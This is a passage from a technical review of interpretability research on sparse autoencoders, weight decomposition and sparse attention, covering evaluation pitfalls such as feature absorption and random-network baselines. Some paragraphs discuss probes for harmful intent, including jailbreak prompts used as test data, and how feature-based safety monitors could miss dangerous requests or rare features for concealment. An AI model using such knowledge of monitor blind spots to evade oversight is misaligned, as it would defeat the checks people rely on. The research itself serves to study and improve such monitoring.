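In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes, which compute a learned weighted sum of activations, to detect harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some probes took the original residual stream as input, and others took the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

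On prompts like those used in training, the probes on the reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower than those on the original stream. On prompts from other datasets, which also used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals), they scored 0.048 lower. The probe on the original stream scored about 0.999 there, so the reconstruction raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, but this barely affected scores on familiar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the gap only to 0.039.

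An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the ideal settings of 3,200 features and 20 active at a time.

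When all the true features were equally common, an autoencoder with the top-k rule recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features, with one kind finding three out of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

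The score can be so high because the features in this setup occur at very uneven frequencies. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder could miss the rarest half with almost no effect on its reconstruction score. This is a serious problem for safety work, because a feature for something like concealing information may well be rare.

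Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovering features from real activations would be even harder than in their test, because real features are correlated. But interference between features is stronger in their test. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference adds a typical error of about 0.45 to the reading of each feature, whose true strength is about 1. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the error is about 0.26. The recovery rates may therefore be too low for real models, but the gap between reconstruction and recovery doesn't depend on the exact rates.

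### Random networks and random dictionaries

One way to check a quality score is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored 100 features per autoencoder automatically, using a language model to judge whether marked tokens in a passage fitted each feature's description.

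In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped those for the trained model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with a new random vector every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that the high scores come from structure already present in the input. A random network still gives the word "serendipitous" the same embedding each time, and much of that pattern survives in later layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires only on "serendipitous", and a language model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may faithfully describe what a random network does, which is mostly to preserve that structure. But a high score is then not evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

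Heap and colleagues found that another measure did separate the trained models from the random copies. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random copies, it was generally lower and didn't rise like this. Entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, since the control with inconsistent embeddings also had high entropy.

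The description scores were also much more informative in small models, where the random copies scored relatively low, than in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the trained model and making parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random values, so training could change only which inputs made each feature fire. In another, they froze the encoder, which fixed what each feature responded to but not its threshold. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. The tests of concept detection and editing come from SAEBench, a standard benchmark suite for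 sparse autoencoders. The main figures for the baselines come mostly from the soft-frozen version.

| Test | Trained | Baselines, headline figure | Decoder or encoder fully frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 30% of features above 0.7 (frozen encoder) |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
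| Changing one attribute of a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.63 |

The figures for fully frozen versions come from slightly different settings. In the concept detection setting, the trained autoencoder also scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of random features will match a given concept by chance and the test picks the best one. In the editing test, the researchers swap features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

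The soft-frozen version is a weaker control than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move a soft-frozen direction a long way toward a real feature. The encoder can also learn in both versions with a constrained decoder. These baselines are therefore partly trained autoencoders, which makes their good results less surprising. The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

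The two studies cast the most doubt on averaged description scores and on detecting a concept from a single best feature. Reconstruction and editing scores still distinguish a trained dictionary from a fully random one, but not from one that has learned only approximate directions. Neither study undermines tests in which the true features are known, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

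Averaging scores across features can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a small group copies the raw activations. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions and the dictionary has 100,000 features, 99% of the features could have excellent descriptions even though the other 1,000 do all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires, so that the opaque features, which are active on nearly every token, lower the average most.

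### Splitting and absorption

Features can split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, as the San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did. Some of these splits may reveal finer distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective rewards narrow features whether or not the model uses them, because they allow a closer fit with fewer active features.

Absorption makes a broad feature unreliable. Suppose the model represents the token "Paris" with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "city" and one for what is specific to Paris. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each would activate both, for a sparsity penalty of 2. Its "Paris" feature could instead point halfway between the two directions. That feature alone, at a strength of √2, would reconstruct the activation exactly and lower the penalty to 1.41, but the "city" feature would not activate on Paris.

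Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. The "city" feature still fires on London, Cairo and Lima, so someone who looked only at its strongest examples would conclude that it detects cities. A safety monitor built on a broad feature for dangerous requests could have a similar gap, missing exactly the requests common enough to have their own feature.

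Absorbed information is still somewhere in the dictionary, and researchers have tried to stop training from rewarding absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, so the small inner dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the narrower features. Smith and colleagues regard them as substantial progress on absorption, but they were among the three kinds of autoencoder that recovered only 7–9% of the rare and common features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

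Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds as a known failure mode of autoencoders. The seed is the random number that sets an autoencoder's starting weights, and a dictionary that changes with the seed can't be the only correct list of the model's features.

### Comparison with linear probes

A dictionary with these faults could still be useful, so Smith and colleagues compared autoencoders with probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They expected a probe using only a few autoencoder features to be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

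The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from different collections, with different jailbreaks and instructions.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The result contributed to the team's decision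 to cut back its work on autoencoders.

Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, an autoencoder could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations that they can't distinguish between. The dictionary may lack important directions, or its features may capture accidental patterns as easily as real ones. The model may also not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly here. A linear probe also needs labeled examples of what it looks for, while an autoencoder needs none.

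The autoencoders helped the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar uses for autoencoders, including detecting poor data, but simpler methods worked about as well. In one dataset of sentences labeled for grammar, a single autoencoder feature predicted correctness about as accurately as the labels did, because many labels were wrong. They also looked for accidental patterns without an autoencoder, by examining the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that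 autoencoder probes didn't consistently beat other methods even under difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical value.

Some results favor autoencoders. Smith and colleagues report that an Anthropic study on detecting biological misuse found a slight advantage for autoencoder features. The study used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with their own attention heads could match this kind of advantage. Smith and colleagues also mention using autoencoders to remove concepts from image generators, audit models and suggest hypotheses about collections of text. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior, where nobody knows in advance what a probe should detect.

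### Features of the activations and features of the model

Better training might fix many of these faults. But Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods studying a layer's activations in isolation will still tend to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses.

They give the example of a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, where later layers read color and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features does best by giving each combination its own feature, because only one feature is then active at a time instead of two. The arithmetic is the same as in the Paris example, but here the autoencoder finds neither of the variables the model uses. A researcher could add a preference for separate color and shape features, but only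 after learning from the later layers that the model uses them.

In another example, ten ReLU neurons together compute x². The next layer uses one weighted sum of the ten, and the other nine directions in their activation space are by-products of the calculation. The activations spread over many directions, and nothing in an autoencoder's training favors the one that matters. A researcher could read this direction off the outgoing weights of a single circuit, but this would be far harder in the case Chughtai and Bushnaq then describe, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. Many of the by-products might even look interpretable, because each would be active mainly on inputs to one calculation.

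In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that the color and shape structure is visible in the activations, so one could find it without looking at what the model computes next. The reply was that the structure's presence doesn't show that the model uses it. The replier also conceded that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title has "may". Transcoders already use information from both sides of a layer, though Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all their examples.

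### Decomposing the weights

Their most radical suggestion was to decompose the weights, which contain everything the model can do, instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) takes its conditions from an earlier method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. The components, each the size of the full list of weights, should add up to the original model. As few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the approach, described it as a kind of "model unmerging" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*.

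Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach furthest. They worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company, with outside collaborators. Storing full copies of the weights would take too much memory, so they wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c measures how far the incoming vector points along V_c and writes that amount along U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent superposition. A leftover matrix holds any difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents.

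A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on each token as a number g between 0 and 1. In training, each subcomponent runs at a strength between its g and 1, so it must stay fully on when g is 1 and can have any strength from 0 to 1 when g is 0. The model's predictions should stay almost the same whichever strengths are chosen. Penalties keep the importance values low and the leftover matrix small.

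The method must count two subcomponents as important if they cancel each other out, because removing only one would change the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* chooses the removal strengths at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also choose them adversarially, adjusting them step by step to damage the predictions as much as possible. A commenter proposed a similar adversarial procedure as a remedy for Drori's misleading circuits.

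The same rule discourages splitting a mechanism into narrower copies. Suppose a mechanism had ten copies, each important on a tenth of the inputs and each writing nearly the same output. When one was needed, the other nine would run at random strengths averaging one half, and the total output would be about 5.5 times the correct size. Another penalty discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. It grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important, so the penalty for one subcomponent that is important 1,000 times in a batch is about 11% larger than the combined penalty for two that are important 500 times each.

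Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were important per token on average. The table shows the loss when different parts of the decomposition run without the leftover matrix. The last column shows the share of the original model's training compute needed to train a model with the same loss.

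| Subcomponents running | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, at random strengths above their importance | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, which replaced only one layer. The 27% overstates how faithful their method is, because the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are still partly running. The last two rows, at 8% to 12%, are the closest counterpart to an autoencoder's reconstruction. That is still a good result for every layer at once, but the two models differ enormously in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes similar training efficiency.

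The adversarial test showed that the subcomponents marked as unimportant are not all harmless in every combination. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the predictions had moved by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 160 steps, they had moved by 25. Setting all the weights to zero moves them by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't be completely robust. A search that adjusts thousands of subcomponents at once can probably add up tiny effects that never coincide in ordinary use, but it is unclear how much damage is acceptable.

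The evidence on splitting was more favorable. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times their main setting, and the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. In ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The weight decomposition also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when all the methods shared an objective, though the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they hadn't been trained for.

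When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents were about as interpretable as the features of conventionally trained transcoders. Some subcomponents, like features in the ParityTransformer, had two unrelated meanings, depending on whether the input pointed along V_c or against it.

Unlike most earlier methods, this one also applies to attention layers. Most subcomponents for queries and keys in the second attention layer had weights in every head, which suggests that single heads may be the wrong unit for studying attention. The researchers also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emoticons.

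Studying weights still requires data. As a commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out, even someone who knows all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell anything about its safety without knowing what A and B are. Bushnaq and colleagues learn the importance values from text and interpret subcomponents from the passages where they matter, so they could miss a mechanism that the text never triggers.

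The announcement of the work, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls the approach "more-or-less ready" to use at scale on models people care about. The largest language model in the published results has four layers and less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019.

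## Changing the model to make later decomposition easier

Researchers apply sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition to a trained model without changing it, however tangled its internal structure is. The hybrid approach from 2022 changes the model slightly to make it easier to decompose. The argument for this approach is that a small enough change should barely reduce the model's performance.

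### Why a small reduction is nearly free

Elhage and colleagues reasoned that training settles on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss. Neither slightly more nor slightly less would lower the loss, so the loss must be flat at that point. Superposition could therefore be reduced slightly without hurting performance.

Call the amount of superposition s and the amount that training settles on s₀. Close to its minimum, a smooth curve looks like a parabola:

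L(s) ≈ L(s₀) + (c/2)(s₀ − s)²

The constant c measures the curvature of the loss. Halving the reduction in superposition quarters the increase in loss, so if 20% less superposition raised the loss by 0.08 nats, 10% less would raise it by 0.02 and 5% less by 0.005. Developers could get such a reduction by adding a penalty λs to the training objective. If the penalty is weak, the best value of s falls by λ/c and the prediction loss rises by λ²/(2c).

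The loss also rises quickly as more superposition is removed. If the parabola held down to zero superposition, removing all of it in this example would increase the loss by 2 nats, 25 times the increase from removing a fifth. The SoLU models had total losses between 1.6 and 3.

The argument doesn't establish how large c is, so the margin could be too small to matter. It also doesn't establish that a small reduction helps. If a layer of 1,000 dimensions holds 10,000 features and the model drops 5% of them, an autoencoder still has to find 9,500 overlapping directions.

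It also assumes that superposition can change gradually and that training has reached a minimum. In the two-feature toy model, the best arrangement jumps from storing one feature to storing both, with nothing useful in between. Liu and colleagues found a smoother response to weight decay in models with many features, so gradual change is more plausible there. However, training of large models usually stops before the loss stops falling, and if more superposition would still lower a model's loss, the loss is not yet flat with respect to superposition.

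The same reasoning applies to any property that training can adjust smoothly, such as how many tokens each attention head reads from. Any mild constraint should therefore raise the loss only slightly, so the size of that rise is less informative than how much easier the model becomes to decompose.

### Penalizing activations

The most direct method is to add an activation penalty during pretraining, like the one that removes superposition from the toy models. This penalty is larger for features spread over more neurons. A feature of length 1 adds 1 to the sum of absolute activations if it lies on a single neuron, but √k if it is spread evenly over k neurons, so over four neurons it adds 0.5 on each, or 2 in total. Elhage and colleagues thought that such a penalty would reduce superposition with almost no loss in performance, without changes to the architecture.

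That was a prediction about language models, and the evidence from toy models is mixed. Jermyn and colleagues' best network with an activation penalty was about as monosemantic as their best network without one, but it had a higher loss. *Incidental polysemanticity* found that the penalty itself caused some neuron sharing. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same line of work showed that noise in the neurons can also cause sharing.

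The penalty makes decomposition easier partly by causing the model to drop its least valuable features, which are often rare ones. A shorter list of features is less useful if it omits the ones a safety researcher would look for. An autoencoder can find a feature in any direction, so lining features up with neurons doesn't help it much. A more direct approach is to penalize the model for whatever the autoencoder decomposes poorly.

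### Training a model together with its autoencoders

*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, an informal post, describes training a small GPT-2-style model together with sparse autoencoders that decompose its activations. The model had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time. The researchers placed autoencoders before and after every layer and added their reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties to the usual prediction loss, so the model learned to produce activations that a few features could rebuild. They divided each reconstruction error by the size of the activations, because otherwise the model could have reduced the error by shrinking its activations.

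They then discarded these autoencoders and trained new ones on the finished model. An autoencoder trained alongside a model might score well only because the two have adapted to each other. With new autoencoders, any improvement must come from the model's weights. The researchers compared ten pairs of models, trained with and without the extra terms, and measured how much the loss rose when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. With about 50 features active, the loss rose less at most layers in the models trained with the extra terms. At layer 3 the gain was less reliable, and the new features were occasionally worse than those from an ordinary model. Replacing the activations at every layer at once also raised the loss less for a given number of active features.

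The regularized models had a slightly lower prediction loss than the ordinary ones. The free-margin argument can't explain this, since a penalty can only raise the loss a model is already minimizing. The researchers suggest that the extra terms reduced overfitting, because the models saw the same small dataset many times. A large model that sees most of its text once would probably not get this benefit, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect prediction loss at scale. The researchers chose strong penalties to make the effect visible and did not test weaker ones. They expect the method to be impractical for most purposes because it trains the autoencoders and the model at the same time.

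### Adapting a finished model to a finished autoencoder

Starting from an ordinary model and an autoencoder already trained on it takes less compute. Researchers insert the autoencoder into the model, keep it fixed, and train small corrections to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4 million. Training adjusts these numbers to bring the model's predictions with the autoencoder in place as close as possible to the original model's predictions without it. This lowers the loss with the autoencoder inserted, at the same number of active features, and improves results on a range of other autoencoder tests.

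When the model is adapted, layers before the autoencoder can learn to write activations that it rebuilds more accurately, or layers after it can learn to work without the information it discards. Either change can improve the score of the adapted model and autoencoder together. The original model still uses the discarded information, so the dictionary hasn't become a better description of it. This objection doesn't apply if people actually use the adapted model with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder is then a sparse bottleneck that developers added late, much like Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks.

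### Making attention sparse after training

Attribution graphs leave attention patterns unexplained, and a single connection between two features can pass through dozens of heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to simplify this by further training existing models so that each head reads from very few tokens.

A penalty on an ordinary head's attention shares would make most of them tiny without making them zero, and information could still pass through, as it did through small activations in the SoLU models. Draye and colleagues therefore added a gate to every possible connection. For the connection from token j to token i, the gate is open with probability

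sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is the query of the reading token and kⱼ is the key of the token it might read from. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. The architecture is otherwise unchanged, so the gates need no new weights and the pretrained ones still work.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction loss. When the loss is below the limit, training automatically puts more weight on closing gates, and when the loss is above it, more weight on prediction. This is a practical way to use the free margin, because developers choose the loss they will accept and the procedure finds how much sparsity that loss allows.

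| Model | Parameters | Original loss | Loss limit | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. The GPT-2 passages were 64 tokens long, so each head has 2,080 possible connections if every token can read from itself and all earlier tokens. On average, fewer than five per head stayed open. A rule that kept each token's strongest connection would have kept 64.

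Draye and colleagues describe performance as preserved, and the sparse OLMo did about as well as the original on most of the benchmarks they tried. The increases of 0.02 and 0.04 nats may slightly understate how much sparsity raised the loss, because the researchers compared the sparse models with the original ones, not with dense copies that had the same extra training. Extra training on text similar to the test passages might have lowered a dense model's loss.

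To measure the gain, the researchers ranked heads and connections by their effect on the answer and counted how many were needed to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the change and 9 afterwards. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

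The number of heads is better evidence than the number of connections, because closing more than 99% of the connections necessarily reduces their count, whether or not the remaining ones are easier to understand. However, OpenAI found in its work on weight-sparse models that ranking can produce much larger circuits than a trained search, so some of the 61 heads may not have been necessary.

Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of one feature's effect on another, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads. Closed gates have exactly zero effect, so the analysis could skip them, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

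One graph covered the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the effect of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the dense model. The researchers could then trace what made these heads attend to "large". The heads' keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries on features for bracketed text.

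However, Draye and colleagues describe the sparse model as reorganizing its connections, so it may compute its predictions differently from the original even when the predictions match. The original may have had 52 redundant heads on the copying task, or further training may have moved their function to the remaining nine. Researchers could check this by disabling the nine heads in the original model and seeing whether it loses the same ability. Sparse attention also doesn't reduce superposition in the residual stream or the MLP layers, so researchers still need a dictionary for those.

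Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. Draye and colleagues leave open whether applying the same pressure during pretraining would produce simpler circuits or different ones.

### Looking for sparse computation in an unchanged model

The connections between features can also be made sparser without touching the model. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two autoencoders together, one on the input x of an MLP layer and one on its output y. Ordinary autoencoders make each list of features sparse, but each output feature may still depend on every active input feature. Farnik and colleagues therefore added a penalty on these dependencies:

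error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σ |∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j|

Here s_x,j is the strength of input feature j, s_y,i is the strength of output feature i, and k is the number of features each autoencoder keeps active. The derivative measures how much output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. When k is 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them can be nonzero, so the penalty is practical to compute. Training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes on the smallest model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary one.

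In a model with 410 million parameters, a moderate penalty removed most of the large entries and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The features scored about the same as ordinary ones on automated descriptions. As with activation penalties, rescaling could lower the penalty without simplifying anything, unless training keeps the directions at a fixed length.

Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the derivatives accurately predict the effects of more than tiny changes. When they reduced an input feature's strength by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the Jacobian predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. So a Jacobian entry near zero usually means the two features are unconnected.

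They also repeated the experiment on models with randomized weights. The trained models had sparser Jacobians than the random ones, and the penalty helped the trained models more. Jacobian sparsity therefore distinguishes trained models from random ones, unlike the automated description scores in Heap and colleagues' largest test. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned. The method has been shown only on single MLP layers, so it doesn't yet give circuits that run through a whole model.

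Because the method leaves the model unchanged, researchers don't have to ask whether they are studying a substitute. However, the method can only find sparse computation that is already there, whereas training can create it.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

OpenAI's bridge method leaves the dense model unchanged and adds a second model that researchers can interpret. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an ordinary dense one and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

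Training combines three kinds of loss. The first is the usual loss for predicting text, applied to the sparse model. The second trains the encoders and decoders to predict one model's activations from the other's, using squared error scaled to the size of the activations. The third penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs. A hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a bridge at a single point and finishes in the other. For example, the dense model might run the first three layers and the sparse model the rest.

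Each loss compensates for a weakness in the others. Two models can predict the same text using different intermediate steps, so matching predictions alone wouldn't be enough. The bridges could also have a small average error but lose a weak signal that later layers use. The hybrid runs penalize this because losing the signal changes the predictions.

Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, because its encoder keeps only the largest values. Its features are the residual channels of the sparse model. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder's features, these come with their connections, which are the sparse model's weights and are few enough to trace.

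Bridges also let researchers test an explanation by steering. A researcher changes one channel in the sparse model, uses the decoder to translate that change into the dense model's activations, and checks whether the dense model's output changes as expected. For instance, if the channel records which quotation mark opened a string, reversing it should make the dense model close the string with the other mark. Success would show that the dense model uses the translated direction, but not that it computes the direction by the same steps as the sparse model, because many different circuits could produce the same signal. Edits of the same size in unrelated directions would be a useful control.

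Gao and colleagues call their results on existing dense models preliminary. A bridged model also needs the extra compute of weight-sparse training, and it can fully replace the dense model it is used to explain only if it is about as capable. If Gao and colleagues are right about the limits of weight sparsity, this rules out full replacements for the most advanced dense models.

### When cleaner scores and clearer circuits come apart

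A penalty can improve one measure of interpretability and leave another unchanged. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, found this in image classifiers. They arranged the units of each attention layer's output on an imaginary grid and added a penalty on differences between the weights of neighboring units:

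α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over neighboring pairs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from the brain's visual areas, where nearby cells tend to respond to similar things. Three models were trained at each of three strengths on photographs from 100 classes.

To measure how concentrated the computation was, they picked the 16 units most active for a class, copied those units' activations from a photograph of that class into the network's run on another photograph, and measured how much the class's score changed. They divided that change by the change from copying the activations of 16 random units.

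| Strength α | Accuracy | Effect of top 16 units relative to random units | Average distance between top units | Selectivity of single units | Active autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 1,274 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 1,306 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 1,134 |

Strengthening the penalty steadily increased the effect of the top units but did not make single units more selective. The selectivity score is 1 for a unit that responds to one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all 100. At every penalty strength the score was about 0.235, which corresponds to responding equally to about 34 classes. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganizes groups of units without separating the meanings within each unit.

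As the free-margin argument would predict, the weak penalty did not reduce accuracy. It raised the effect of the top units but did not reliably reduce the number of active autoencoder features. The strong penalty reduced that number by 11%, but accuracy also fell by 1.6 points. Differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features across the nine models, so the strong penalty may have reduced the number simply because the model learned less.

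Other details weaken the results. The paper describes an autoencoder that keeps 32 features active, so counts above 1,000 must come from a different autoencoder, which was barely sparse. The top units weren't chosen by their position on the grid. With the weak penalty, they were no closer together than in the ordinary model, and with the strong one they were only 6% closer. So the penalty seems to have concentrated the computation in fewer units without gathering them in one place, and the term "topographic clusters" overstates how close together they are. The statistical evidence is strongest when the 20 classes tested in each model count as separate experiments. Comparing only the three pairs of models gives p = 0.08.

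Autoencoder scores can also mislead by improving when the computation hasn't become clearer. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* acknowledges that a model could achieve better scores by combining several features into one, but reports no sign of this. Suppose a model represents "written in French" and "about France" separately, and the two usually occur together. If the model merges them, an autoencoder needs one active feature instead of two on most inputs that involve either. Its sparsity score improves, and the prediction loss rises only on the few inputs where just one is present. The merged feature may even look easy to interpret, because its strongest examples are French texts about France.

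Researchers could test whether the penalty merges distinct properties by training on data with known features, such as Yang and colleagues' chess records or Tamkin and colleagues' artificial 100-state machine, and checking whether the model still represents each property separately. In an ordinary language model, they could train probes on inputs where two properties that usually occur together disagree, such as English articles about France. If the probes do worse on the penalized model than on the original, the penalized model has lost the distinction. If they do equally well on both models' full activations but worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction, the penalized model still has the distinction and the autoencoder has missed it.

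Researchers also need to compare models of equal accuracy, because a weaker model may look simpler only because it has learned less. Ranka and colleagues leave this comparison to future work. If a penalty applies to only one part of a network, researchers would also have to examine the other parts. After making attention sparse, for example, they could train identical autoencoders on the MLP layers of both models and compare the reconstruction errors at the same number of active features. A higher error in the sparse model would suggest that some of the complexity had moved from attention into the MLP layers.

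## How research effort moved between the strategies from 2022 to 2026

Anthropic's interpretability researchers initially preferred to change the model. When Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU in June 2022, they expected that avoiding superposition during training, if it was possible, would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. They compared themselves to engineers who must take apart an unfamiliar program but can also design the hardware it runs on. They thought many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how hard they are to understand, and they hoped to find the easiest ones to understand and persuade other developers to use them.

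By October 2023, the team had changed its mind about avoiding superposition in training. Bricken and colleagues had tried all three remedies from the toy-model paper. They had been willing to accept worse predictions for a model that was easy to analyze, but they called the approach "fundamentally non-viable" because single neurons kept several meanings even after superposition was gone.

Post-hoc decomposition had also gone badly until Anthropic's researchers replaced the standard algorithms, which overfitted, with the sparse autoencoder. They abandoned training with sparse activations and used this method instead. Their argument concerned only sparse activations and left open whether sparse weights would do better.

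### Two years of sparse autoencoders

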